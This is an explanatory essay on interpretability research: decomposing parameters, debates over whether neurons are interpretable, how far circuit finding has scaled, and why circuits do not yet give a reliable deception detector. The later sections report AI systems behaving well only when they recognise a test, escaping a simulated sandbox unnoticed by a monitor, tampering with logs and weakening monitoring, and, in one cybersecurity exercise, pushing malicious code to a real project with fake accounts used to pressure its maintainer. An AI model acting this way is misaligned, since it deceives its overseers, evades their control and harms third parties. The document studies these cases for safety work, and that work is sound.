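The decomposed model has four layers and 67 million parameters, which makes it smaller than GPT-2 small. The method doesn't decompose the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, which leaves about 28 million parameters. It used about 10,000 pieces, and an average of 205 of them mattered at each token. The table gives the model's loss with different sets of pieces. The last column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

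| Pieces kept | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Dispensable pieces reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the pieces that supposedly matter therefore gives a model about as good as the original was after an eighth of its training. That is respectable for this field. An earlier sparse autoencoder that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 scored 10% on the same measure, although the models are too different for a close comparison.

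The adversarial test went worse. The KL divergence was 0.83 after a 20-step search for damaging multipliers, but 25.3 after 160 steps. Changing some combinations of supposedly dispensable pieces still does great damage. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but someone trying to rule out hidden mechanisms can't safely ignore a piece just because its estimated importance is zero.

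The pieces in the attention layers often span several heads. For example, one piece on the query side and another on the key side together detect "it" with a form of the verb "to be". Attention heads, the units in most circuits found by hand, may therefore not be the natural units. The researchers also used their understanding of the pieces to manually edit how the model predicts emotions.

The method lost less performance than transcoders for the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained and tested on matching objectives. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) presents a successor that is meant to scale better and describes each piece by what it reads, what it writes and when it matters.

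### Whether the classic evidence was misread

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, thinks researchers abandoned neurons for the wrong reasons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that drew wide attention in October 2026, he argues that he and others misread the evidence for superposition.

The main example in *Zoom In* was a car feature that InceptionV1 seemed to spread over several dog neurons, so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that nothing in the later layers reads that combination of neurons, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he also now thinks the neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape they share.

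When researchers first examined InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames this on the network's architecture and on weak tools. He retrained the network with newer architectural features, keeping its size and data the same, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If lack of space causes superposition, neurons in the smaller networks should mix more unrelated concepts. Instead, they covered broader categories, such as one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular types. This is the strongest part of his case because the two explanations predict different results. But an image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed set of categories, while a language model may need far more concepts, many of them rare,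 and small artificial networks do use superposition when features are rare. His results therefore make superposition unnecessary as an explanation for InceptionV1, but they don't show that language models avoid it.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends its role step by step during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". But a chain of associations can connect almost any two topics, so recursive generalization could become one of the easily patched explanations that Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn about. Watching a neuron develop during training is a better test than deciding afterwards that its topics are related. Cammarata says the pattern has held everywhere he has looked.

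In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The new figures depend on how much weak activity the auditor includes. One neuron's strongest activity concerns the *Titanic*, for instance, but its weaker activity extends to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata warns against treating the percentages as precise.

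### What neuron descriptions can predict

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested similar claims more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks.

They first removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. The remaining 7.8% therefore account for most of its ability to predict ordinary text. But the 2.9% rise isn't obviously negligible, because a small rise in loss can mean a considerable loss of ability. The two models may differ, but in the 67-million-parameter model from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the same rise would bring the loss to about 2.79, a level that model had reached somewhere between 27% and 82% of the way through training. The average loss also barely reflects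 rare inputs. If a backdoor relied on weak activations, removing them would disable it without noticeably changing the loss.

Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write short descriptions of them. A second model used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text makes the task fairly easy, because even the description "Colorado" would separate most passages that activate a Colorado neuron from random ones, though it might not separate them from passages about Utah.

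A description that predicts whether a neuron fires with 95% accuracy still produces many false alarms if the neuron seldom fires. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the description is wrong for 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. Among 1,000 passages, the description would probably flag the one that activates the neuron, along with about 50 that don't.

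A more demanding test replaces a neuron's real activity with activity that a model predicts from the description, token by token. In the range where neurons fire strongly, this recovered 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that was restorable, the simulation would recover about 0.006. The description would then miss more than a quarter of the restorable effect, as well as the 0.002 that could not be restored.

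Simulating one neuron is also much easier than simulating a layer, where the errors combine. EleutherAI's *Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?* simulated the neurons of a sparse MLP from their explanations, and the model's loss rose about as much as when the MLP's output was replaced with zeros. This result doesn't contradict the 73%, because the experiment used different explanations and a different kind of network. But it shows that explanations that look reasonable can be useless as a replacement for the real computation.

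The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something that drives the neurons, though they may miss other causes. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single role or a dominant one. They also describe a Colorado neuron with a rare second role involving tornadoes, and accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

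The stronger a neuron's activity, the better the descriptions fit it. Most of the neurons' influence comes from activity above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and the descriptions are much less informative about the 94% in between.

### Support from other teams

Researchers outside Goodfire have also found neurons more useful than their reputation suggests. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds the token "John" for both.

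In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This work was done in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) also uses neurons to help audit models. The result weakens the argument that neurons are hopelessly mixed, but it concerns what a neuron writes on one occasion. Predicting when it will write "John" still requires knowing all the unrelated inputs that activate it.

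A circuit can be large even when its neurons are understandable. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a model's answer about a fact usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent related concepts. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 neurons to control subject–verb agreement. So an ordinary model could have mostly understandable neurons and still use far more of them for a task than one of OpenAI's sparse models.

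### Objections to the neuron results

Several researchers think Cammarata's essay claims too much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Cammarata says that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

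Goodfire sells interpretability work, so it benefits commercially if customers believe that ordinary models are easy to understand. OpenAI had also held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. These commercial interests are a reason to want independent replications, which researchers can attempt because the Qwen models are open. The findings of Shone and Dunlap help somewhat, but they used different measures.

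The choice of test text may matter more than any of this. The pseudonymous critic testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that safety researchers want to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so success on familiar text isn't enough. An explanation can fail on new text, as with the BERT neuron that seemed to follow a clear pattern on one dataset and a different one on another.

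The critic suggests testing the descriptions on invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, random strings of words, unusual tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, and attempts to get past a model's safeguards. A neuron's rare second role is most likely to matter on text like this, and comparisons using randomly sampled text would seldom reveal it. A useful description should also predict the model's behaviour better than a person could by reading the prompt.

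## How far circuit finding has scaled

Circuit finding can scale in at least four ways. Researchers can study larger models, explain more complex behaviours, explain a larger share of what a model does, or spend less human work on each explanation. Progress in one doesn't guarantee progress in the others. The evidence of progress is much better for model size than for the share of what a model does that has been explained.

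### Larger models

In 2023, most of what researchers knew about circuits in language models came from GPT-2 small and even smaller networks. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied the same tools to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D, a task that smaller models can't do. A seven-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla chose the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as guessing, and scored 32% when judged on the text of the answer instead. The full model chose the right letter 68% of the time.

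Lieberum and colleagues studied only how Chinchilla gets from the right multiple-choice answer to its letter, not how it determines which answer is right. They also limited the study to six subjects on which Chinchilla did well.

Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, so patching them one by one would take thousands of runs. But the final logits are a sum of what the components write, so a single run is enough to calculate every component's direct effect on the four letters:

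Δ = *W*_U *f* / RMS

Here *f* is the component's output, *W*_U is the part of the output matrix for the tokens A to D, and RMS is a scaling factor taken from the same run. Lieberum and colleagues then subtracted the average over the four letters. If a head adds 3 to the logit of A and 1 to each of the other three, the average is 1.5, so its net effect on A is 1.5. The subtraction leaves out the head's role in making the model answer with a letter at all.

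Only 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When Lieberum and colleagues copied the activity of all 45 from one question into a run on another, they recovered most of the model's accuracy on the first question. But these components come late in the computation, so the test shows that the answer passes through them without showing how the model reached it.

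Each label comes before its answer, and a position in a transformer can't receive information from later ones, so the position of "B" holds no information about the text of answer B. Yet the attention patterns show that some heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call correct letter heads, attend from the last position directly to the right label, which they then copy. Other heads, called "content gatherer" heads, bring information about the right answer's text to the last position, where it becomes part of the correct letter heads' query. Lieberum and colleagues had not tested every connection in this account.

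They then tried to work out what the queries and keys mean. They could compress both to three dimensions without making the heads perform any worse on ordinary questions. In this space, the keys for the four labels form the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query points towards the correct label's corner. The compression works partly because there are only four labels, and four points never need more than three dimensions once their average is subtracted.

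Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions represent a label's place in a list, such as "second item". If so, the heads should work with any labels. They worked just as well when the researchers changed the punctuation between answers or removed the introductory sentence. But with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the performance, so part of what the heads use must be specific to A, B, C and D. The test with the numbers 1 to 4 was uninformative because Chinchilla did badly on it and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

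Logit attribution, attention pattern analysis and activation patching all worked on a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 small. It was harder to determine what information the heads were using. Lieberum and colleagues summarized the correct letter heads in a few lines of pseudocode, but warned that its variable names were only approximately right. They expected this imprecision to matter on unusual inputs, such as a list labelled 1, 2, C, D.

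Later circuit research didn't move steadily to larger models. The largest model in the shared benchmark for circuit searches has eight billion parameters, Gao and Gao studied in-context learning in models with three to four billion, and the open library for attribution graphs supports models with up to 14 billion. Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which it released in October 2024 as its lightweight model. Success on that model is only indirect evidence that circuit finding would work on the far more capable models of 2026.

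Neuron studies have covered larger models. Tigges and colleagues worked on one with 35 billion parameters, and Cammarata reports that most neurons are understandable in models with trillions, such as Kimi K3. To find a circuit, though, a researcher who has described the neurons must still find out which ones work together and test the result. Size alone has not stopped the tools from running, but a larger model may use more parts for the same job.

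### More complex behaviours

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to study behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is more complicated than choosing a letter. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph led from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but it also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore did use the state as an intermediate step, although it also used the direct route.

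Another experiment concerned planning. The model had to write a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, though Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise until it needed a rhyme. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The same kind of change at other positions had no effect on the last word.

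This is good evidence for planning in that poem. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not always plan, or the replacement model may lack features for some planned words.

These behaviours are more sophisticated than copying a name, but each graph still explains the choice of a single token, given the text so far. An AI agent may write thousands of tokens, run programs and read the results before doing anything of interest. Suppose an agent writes "I should look at the test file" and later edits the file to make a failing test pass. A graph for the edit might lead back to that sentence. Explaining why the agent wrote the sentence would take another graph, which might lead back to still earlier text.

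*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, says that most existing techniques struggle with agents, complex environments and long written reasoning. Models also sample many tokens at random from the likely ones, and each choice affects everything that follows. Circuit finding has progressed to harder single steps but has achieved much less on long sequences of them.

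### The share of a model's behaviour explained

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they warn that this success rate is difficult to quantify precisely. It depends on what they found satisfying and which prompts they chose. A random sample of users' prompts might give a very different number.

Lindsey and colleagues say that even in the successful cases they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so the result doesn't mean that they understood a quarter of the model. Nearly every prompt involved several mechanisms working in parallel, and the published diagrams heavily simplify the graphs. Even a satisfying explanation of how the model handles one prompt can therefore be incomplete.

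The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. A ten-token prompt could therefore involve at most about 2,350 of them, fewer than one in 12,000. Explaining every one of those would still leave almost all of the 30 million unexplained.

Jacob Hilton estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model. This is much lower than the one-quarter figure but doesn't contradict it, because his estimate is a guess about mechanisms, while the one-quarter figure counts prompts. Neither figure rests on an agreed method of measurement.

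The one-quarter success rate reflects the tools available in March 2025. QK attributions, which appeared four months later, addressed one major gap by showing why an attention head attends where it does. Better tools might succeed on more prompts, but that would not rule out a hidden mechanism elsewhere in the model.

### Human work per explanation

Attribution graphs have made successful explanations much quicker to produce. Wang and colleagues had to build the indirect-object circuit from a long series of patching experiments. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person with a graph can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, though testing the explanation takes longer.

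These times apply when the method works. If three prompts in four yield nothing satisfying, and each failure takes as long as a success, one good explanation takes four to eight hours. The times also leave out the work of training the replacement model and building the software for reading graphs. Lindsey and colleagues found the raw data not particularly useful without a good interactive display.

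Reading graphs would still be far too slow to check everything a model does. An agent that writes 10,000 tokens makes 10,000 predictions. If each prediction's graph took an hour to read, a person would need about five years of full-time work to read them all. An investigator could read only the graphs for the decisive tokens, but would first need a way to identify those tokens.

Part of the work is grouping the features, which Ameisen and colleagues had to do by hand. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a program that measures how each feature responds as one concept in a prompt changes, then groups features that respond alike. On two simple circuits about capital cities, the resulting graphs had an average completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, so nearly half of the influence on the output didn't trace back to the prompt through the features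 in the graph. Two familiar examples are too few to show that the program would work on a behaviour nobody has explained yet.

AI agents can now do more of the investigation. Tigges and colleagues used them to run experiments on neurons and describe the results. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent select relevant neurons by reading automated descriptions of each neuron and the passages that activate it most strongly. Nanda and colleagues consider it one of the field's successes that researchers have made some investigations systematic enough for agents to carry out. Cammarata wants large numbers of agents to test explanations of neurons and circuits.

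Using AI agents to read attribution graphs is probably the most promising kind of scaling, since the agents will improve along with other AI systems. It could also increase coverage, because a team that can examine a million prompts will find mechanisms that a team limited to a hundred would miss. But an agent has the same information as a person reading the same graph, so it can't trace a path any further when the path ends at an error node.

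### Google DeepMind's change of priority

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the field's goal as something like an MRI scan that would fully reveal how an AI model works. He wrote that recent breakthroughs had persuaded him the field was on the right track. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had become less hopeful. That September, the podcaster Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda by summarising his view that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

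On 1 December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that their team had turned from complete reverse engineering to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now start from a safety problem and choose a proxy task, a test on today's models that should indicate progress on that problem. They try the simplest methods first, sometimes only changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning.

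Their main example is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted from the model's activity a direction associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and did not need a full account of how the model recognises a test. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

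The team also regretted that, for much of 2024, it had judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity with a given number of active features. A perfect reconstruction would have been excellent, but nobody knew how much a slightly smaller error mattered. Practical tests were more informative. They showed, for example, that the team had been mostly wrong to predict that classifiers built on a few of these features would cope better with unfamiliar data. The team still considers the autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

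Nanda and colleagues give several reasons for thinking that full reverse engineering is still far off:

- Networks may spread features across layers, which makes them harder to separate.
- The errors of sparse autoencoders and similar tools show no sign of disappearing.
- Backup behaviour makes it hard to learn a component's role by intervening on it.
- Agents that use tools and take many steps are much more complicated than a single prediction.
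- Models built to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough at the frontier.

They also argue that newer models show behaviour that earlier models didn't and that is worth investigating now, such as scheming and cheating on tasks. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it gives particular weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence arrives within two to five years. Someone confident that it is much further away would have less reason to hurry, though Nanda and colleagues argue that frequent practical tests would help even then.

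A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* disagreed with this reasoning, arguing that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that most progress comes from smaller steps. The historical examples show that science can have unpredictable uses, but not that this particular science will succeed, or that it will do so before it is needed.

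Researchers also disagree about how to measure progress. Leo Gao wants to judge explanations by how well they do on the strictest tests of understanding. Nanda and colleagues think ambitious work should be judged by its results on practical tasks, like any other work. Either measure can mislead, because a small improvement on a strict test may have no practical value, and a method can succeed on a task for the wrong reason. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but fail on more careful deception.

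### Anthropic's change of priority

Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. During 2026, it moved much of its effort to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also began to study models at other levels of abstraction.

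Reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective for noticing problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, developers will soon need tools that inspect internal activity directly.

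The team also has more incidents to investigate. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Explaining such an incident often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" or what in its situation influenced its decision. Lindsey regards these as natural questions for interpretability, and they are much narrower than asking for every mechanism in the model.

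Lindsey acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while translating internal activity into text is showing more promise. The team's shift toward applied work therefore reflects both the pressure of current problems and disappointing progress toward a complete account. The team continues to do basic research alongside the applied work.

### Whether full explanation is out of reach

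A research team can sensibly abandon a goal it believes is achievable. If full explanation would take 20 years and the team expects dangerous systems in five, or if another project would do more good, it should work on something else. Most of Lindsey's reasons are of this kind, as are DeepMind's arguments about timing. They would hold even if every network were known to have a short, complete explanation.

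The obstacles on DeepMind's list should lower confidence in the goal itself, because two experienced teams with access to leading models worked on it for years and found it harder than they had hoped. But the evidence mostly concerns particular methods. Persistent errors in sparse autoencoders show that this way of dividing up a network is inadequate, and different units might not have the same errors. The hardness results of Adolfi and colleagues don't settle whether the goal is achievable either, since they describe worst-case networks. Nanda and colleagues say they can't rule out that more ambitious goals would work with enough time and investment, and they don't want all such research to stop.

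Some researchers are continuing to work on circuit finding. Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI train sparse models with circuits people can read, and others at Goodfire divide up a network's weights. Cammarata now thinks detailed understanding is far more attainable than he feared, and calls his retrained version of InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. If he is right about language models too, researchers could work with a network's own neurons and avoid the errors of a separately trained replacement. Backup behaviour and long sequences of actions would still be difficult.

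A stronger case against full explanation would need evidence that the same obstacle remains across many methods and choices of unit, or that the shortest adequate explanation of a trained model is too long for people to use even with help from AI. Slow progress after 2026 would be weaker evidence than it might seem, because fewer people at two of the leading laboratories would be working on the problem.

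## Why circuits do not yet give a reliable deception detector

Deception is the strongest reason to look inside a model, because a deceptive model's behaviour is poor evidence about it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compares testing a model for deceit from the outside to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists, since the answers might be worth something but are not reliable. He hopes that researchers will eventually be able to give leading models a "brain scan" that would very probably reveal a tendency to lie or seek power. In April 2025, he wrote that Anthropic wanted interpretability to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027. He also thought that looking inside models would help to settle a polarised debate, because nobody had yet caught a model "red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts and theoretical arguments persuaded only some people.

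Behavioural tests have since become less informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour may show only how it acts during tests.

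Monitoring a model's reasoning or actions is also getting harder. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. The report also describes a test in which models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor,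 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

These results make a detector that reads internal activity more valuable, but they don't make one easier to build.

### What a detector has to establish

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. A detector therefore has to establish what the model believes, what it says, and whether it intends the difference to mislead.

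Suppose a coding agent writes that all the tests passed when one of them failed. It could write this same sentence for four different reasons. If the agent misread the log, it believes what it says. If the user asked for a story about a dishonest programmer, the agent knows the sentence is false but isn't trying to fool anyone. If training rewarded reports of success, the sentence may be a habit unrelated to what the user will think. It is strategic deception only if the agent writes it to make the user believe it and approve the code.

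Habit and strategy are the hardest of these to tell apart. Smith and colleagues borrow a comparison from research on animals. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the other players will think. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play could be acting from habit or strategy. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, habit is the better explanation.

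The same kind of experiment works on models. A researcher could tell the coding agent that the user will read the test log. If the agent still claims success, the claim is probably a habit. If it admits the failure, that is some evidence that the earlier claim was strategic, though the warning might also have made the agent read the log more carefully.

Beliefs are just as hard to identify. Smith and colleagues say that a model has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict its behaviour. This works well for animals because people can usually guess what an animal wants and then infer from its actions what it believes. Nobody knows what a language model wants, if anything, so many combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same action.

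A model's beliefs can also change with the prompt. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the instructions changed what Gemini believed about itself, which would make "I am Qwen" an honest mistake. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. A detector that assumed Gemini always believes it is Gemini would have called "I am Qwen" a lie in both cases.

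### Why there may be no single deception circuit

The circuits in GPT-2 small perform tasks that researchers defined by a type of prompt and a correct answer. Deceptive statements instead share a relation between belief, statement and purpose, which a model might produce in many ways.

A detector would be easiest to build if one feature were active whenever the model deceived. A feature that distinguishes true statements from false ones would also help, even if the model doesn't use it to deceive. But Smith and colleagues expect simple, habitual kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms with little in common. Rai and colleagues found that a search can merge two mechanisms into one circuit, so finding one circuit for a collection of lies wouldn't prove that the lies share a mechanism.

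Deception could even follow a regular pattern without any internal part dedicated to it. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside so that another can attack. Opponents can learn to expect these attacks, yet the program may contain nothing that represents them, because each one results from a general search through possible moves. Smith and colleagues don't think language models work quite like this, and the example shows only that a system can have a recognisable habit without an identifiable internal cause.

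A model may also have no deceptive thoughts when it is inspected. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a sceptical essay, uses this as an argument against finding deception in advance. It quotes the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who says that a model that has never had a chance to seize power needn't have planned what it would do with one, just as a factory cleaning robot needn't plan for being in a jungle. The model might cooperate with its overseers because that is a good way to gain influence in general.

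Hubinger's argument is much weaker against a detector that runs all the time. A model that is deceiving someone has to work out what to say, and some of that work might be visible. Smith and colleagues point out that in 2025 the most sophisticated deceptive models shared one consistent mechanism, because they needed to write their plans down. GPT-6 Astra can solve much harder problems without writing out its reasoning, which suggests that some deceptions won't require a written plan.

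### Proving that nothing is there

Failing to find a deceptive circuit is only weak evidence that none exists, because an explanation can miss a rare trigger and an attribution graph can end in error nodes. Neel Nanda asks whether researchers would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could rule out deception.

One reply is that safety decisions don't usually require proof. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, an analysis of the models' actual training, and an assessment of the finished models. Several independent arguments can justify more confidence than any one of them. But these arguments are not fully independent if a model can tell when it is being tested, and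 the report lists the possibility that such awareness goes undetected among its limitations. It also accepts that misalignment confined to particular situations may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

Anthropic has already had to revise a conclusion it reached this way. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, because incidents during cybersecurity tests made it less certain.

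A commenter on an essay by Nanda proposed a much easier goal. In the commenter's view, a capable and nearly aligned model will either hide its remaining faults and pass them on to its successors, or help people correct them. Researchers would then only need to know whether deception was high and rising or low and falling, which wouldn't require a list of every feature. They would still need a measurement that rises when deception rises, and nobody can check that a measurement does this without some known cases of deception.

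### The shortage of confirmed cases

Smith and colleagues think the main obstacle to deception detection is the lack of known cases. To be 95% confident that a detector catches at least 99% of deceptions, a tester would need to see it catch about 300 confirmed cases without a miss, and those cases would have to resemble the deceptions that matter. In 2025, Smith and colleagues knew of no suitable set of clear examples.

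Many existing examples look more like fiction. In one from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays an agent guarding a secret facility under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied it, which counts as dishonest because its instructions describe a breach. But it also described itself snapping to attention and masking its face, as if writing a scene. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the author of such prompts was likely to have, it very often guessed AI safety or AI research, but it seldom did so for prompts from real applications. They admit that such questions may raise a suspicion the model didn't have before.

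In another test, researchers ask a model a question about viruses and tell it that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon. If the model knows the right answer, a wrong one looks like a deliberate lie. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, gave wrong answers but often went on to explain that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to reveal this. Gemma may have been trying to refuse while following the instruction to answer with one letter, though it may also have tried to deceive and done it badly.

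Researchers have several ways around the problem, and Smith and colleagues consider them helpful but insufficient:

- They can look for any statement that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Such statements are easier to collect, but someone still has to establish what the model believes and decide whether fiction counts. The method would also miss a model that misleads people with carefully chosen truths.
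- They can use cases in which the model writes down its intention to deceive. These are easy to label, but a detector tested only on them may recognise talk of deception and miss deception that the model doesn't put into words.
- They can train a model to deceive, which may teach it a reflex instead of an intention.
- They can study agents, whose actions sometimes contradict their words. If the coding agent says that every test passed and then deletes the failing one, it probably knew about the failure. But natural behaviour has many possible causes, and rewards during training could have produced the whole sequence as a habit.

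A detector developed on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but without confirmed cases of strategic lying, nobody could tell whether the detector worked on them.

### A case from 2026

A more serious example appeared the following year. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that involved retrieving a piece of data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

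Nobody had asked for the fake accounts, and they were meant to mislead, but it is still unclear what the model believed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. If it believed this, the fake accounts were closer to moves in a game. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

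Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. This is sensible for judging whether a model is safe, but it doesn't provide the label a deception detector needs. Newer models behave better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this came from better training or from awareness of being tested.

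Possible cases of deception are easier to label when the model's reasoning is readable. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, while their written reasoning remained transparent. Such cases could help calibrate a detector, but they are also where it is least needed, because people can read the reasoning instead.

### Harmless parts and dangerous combinations

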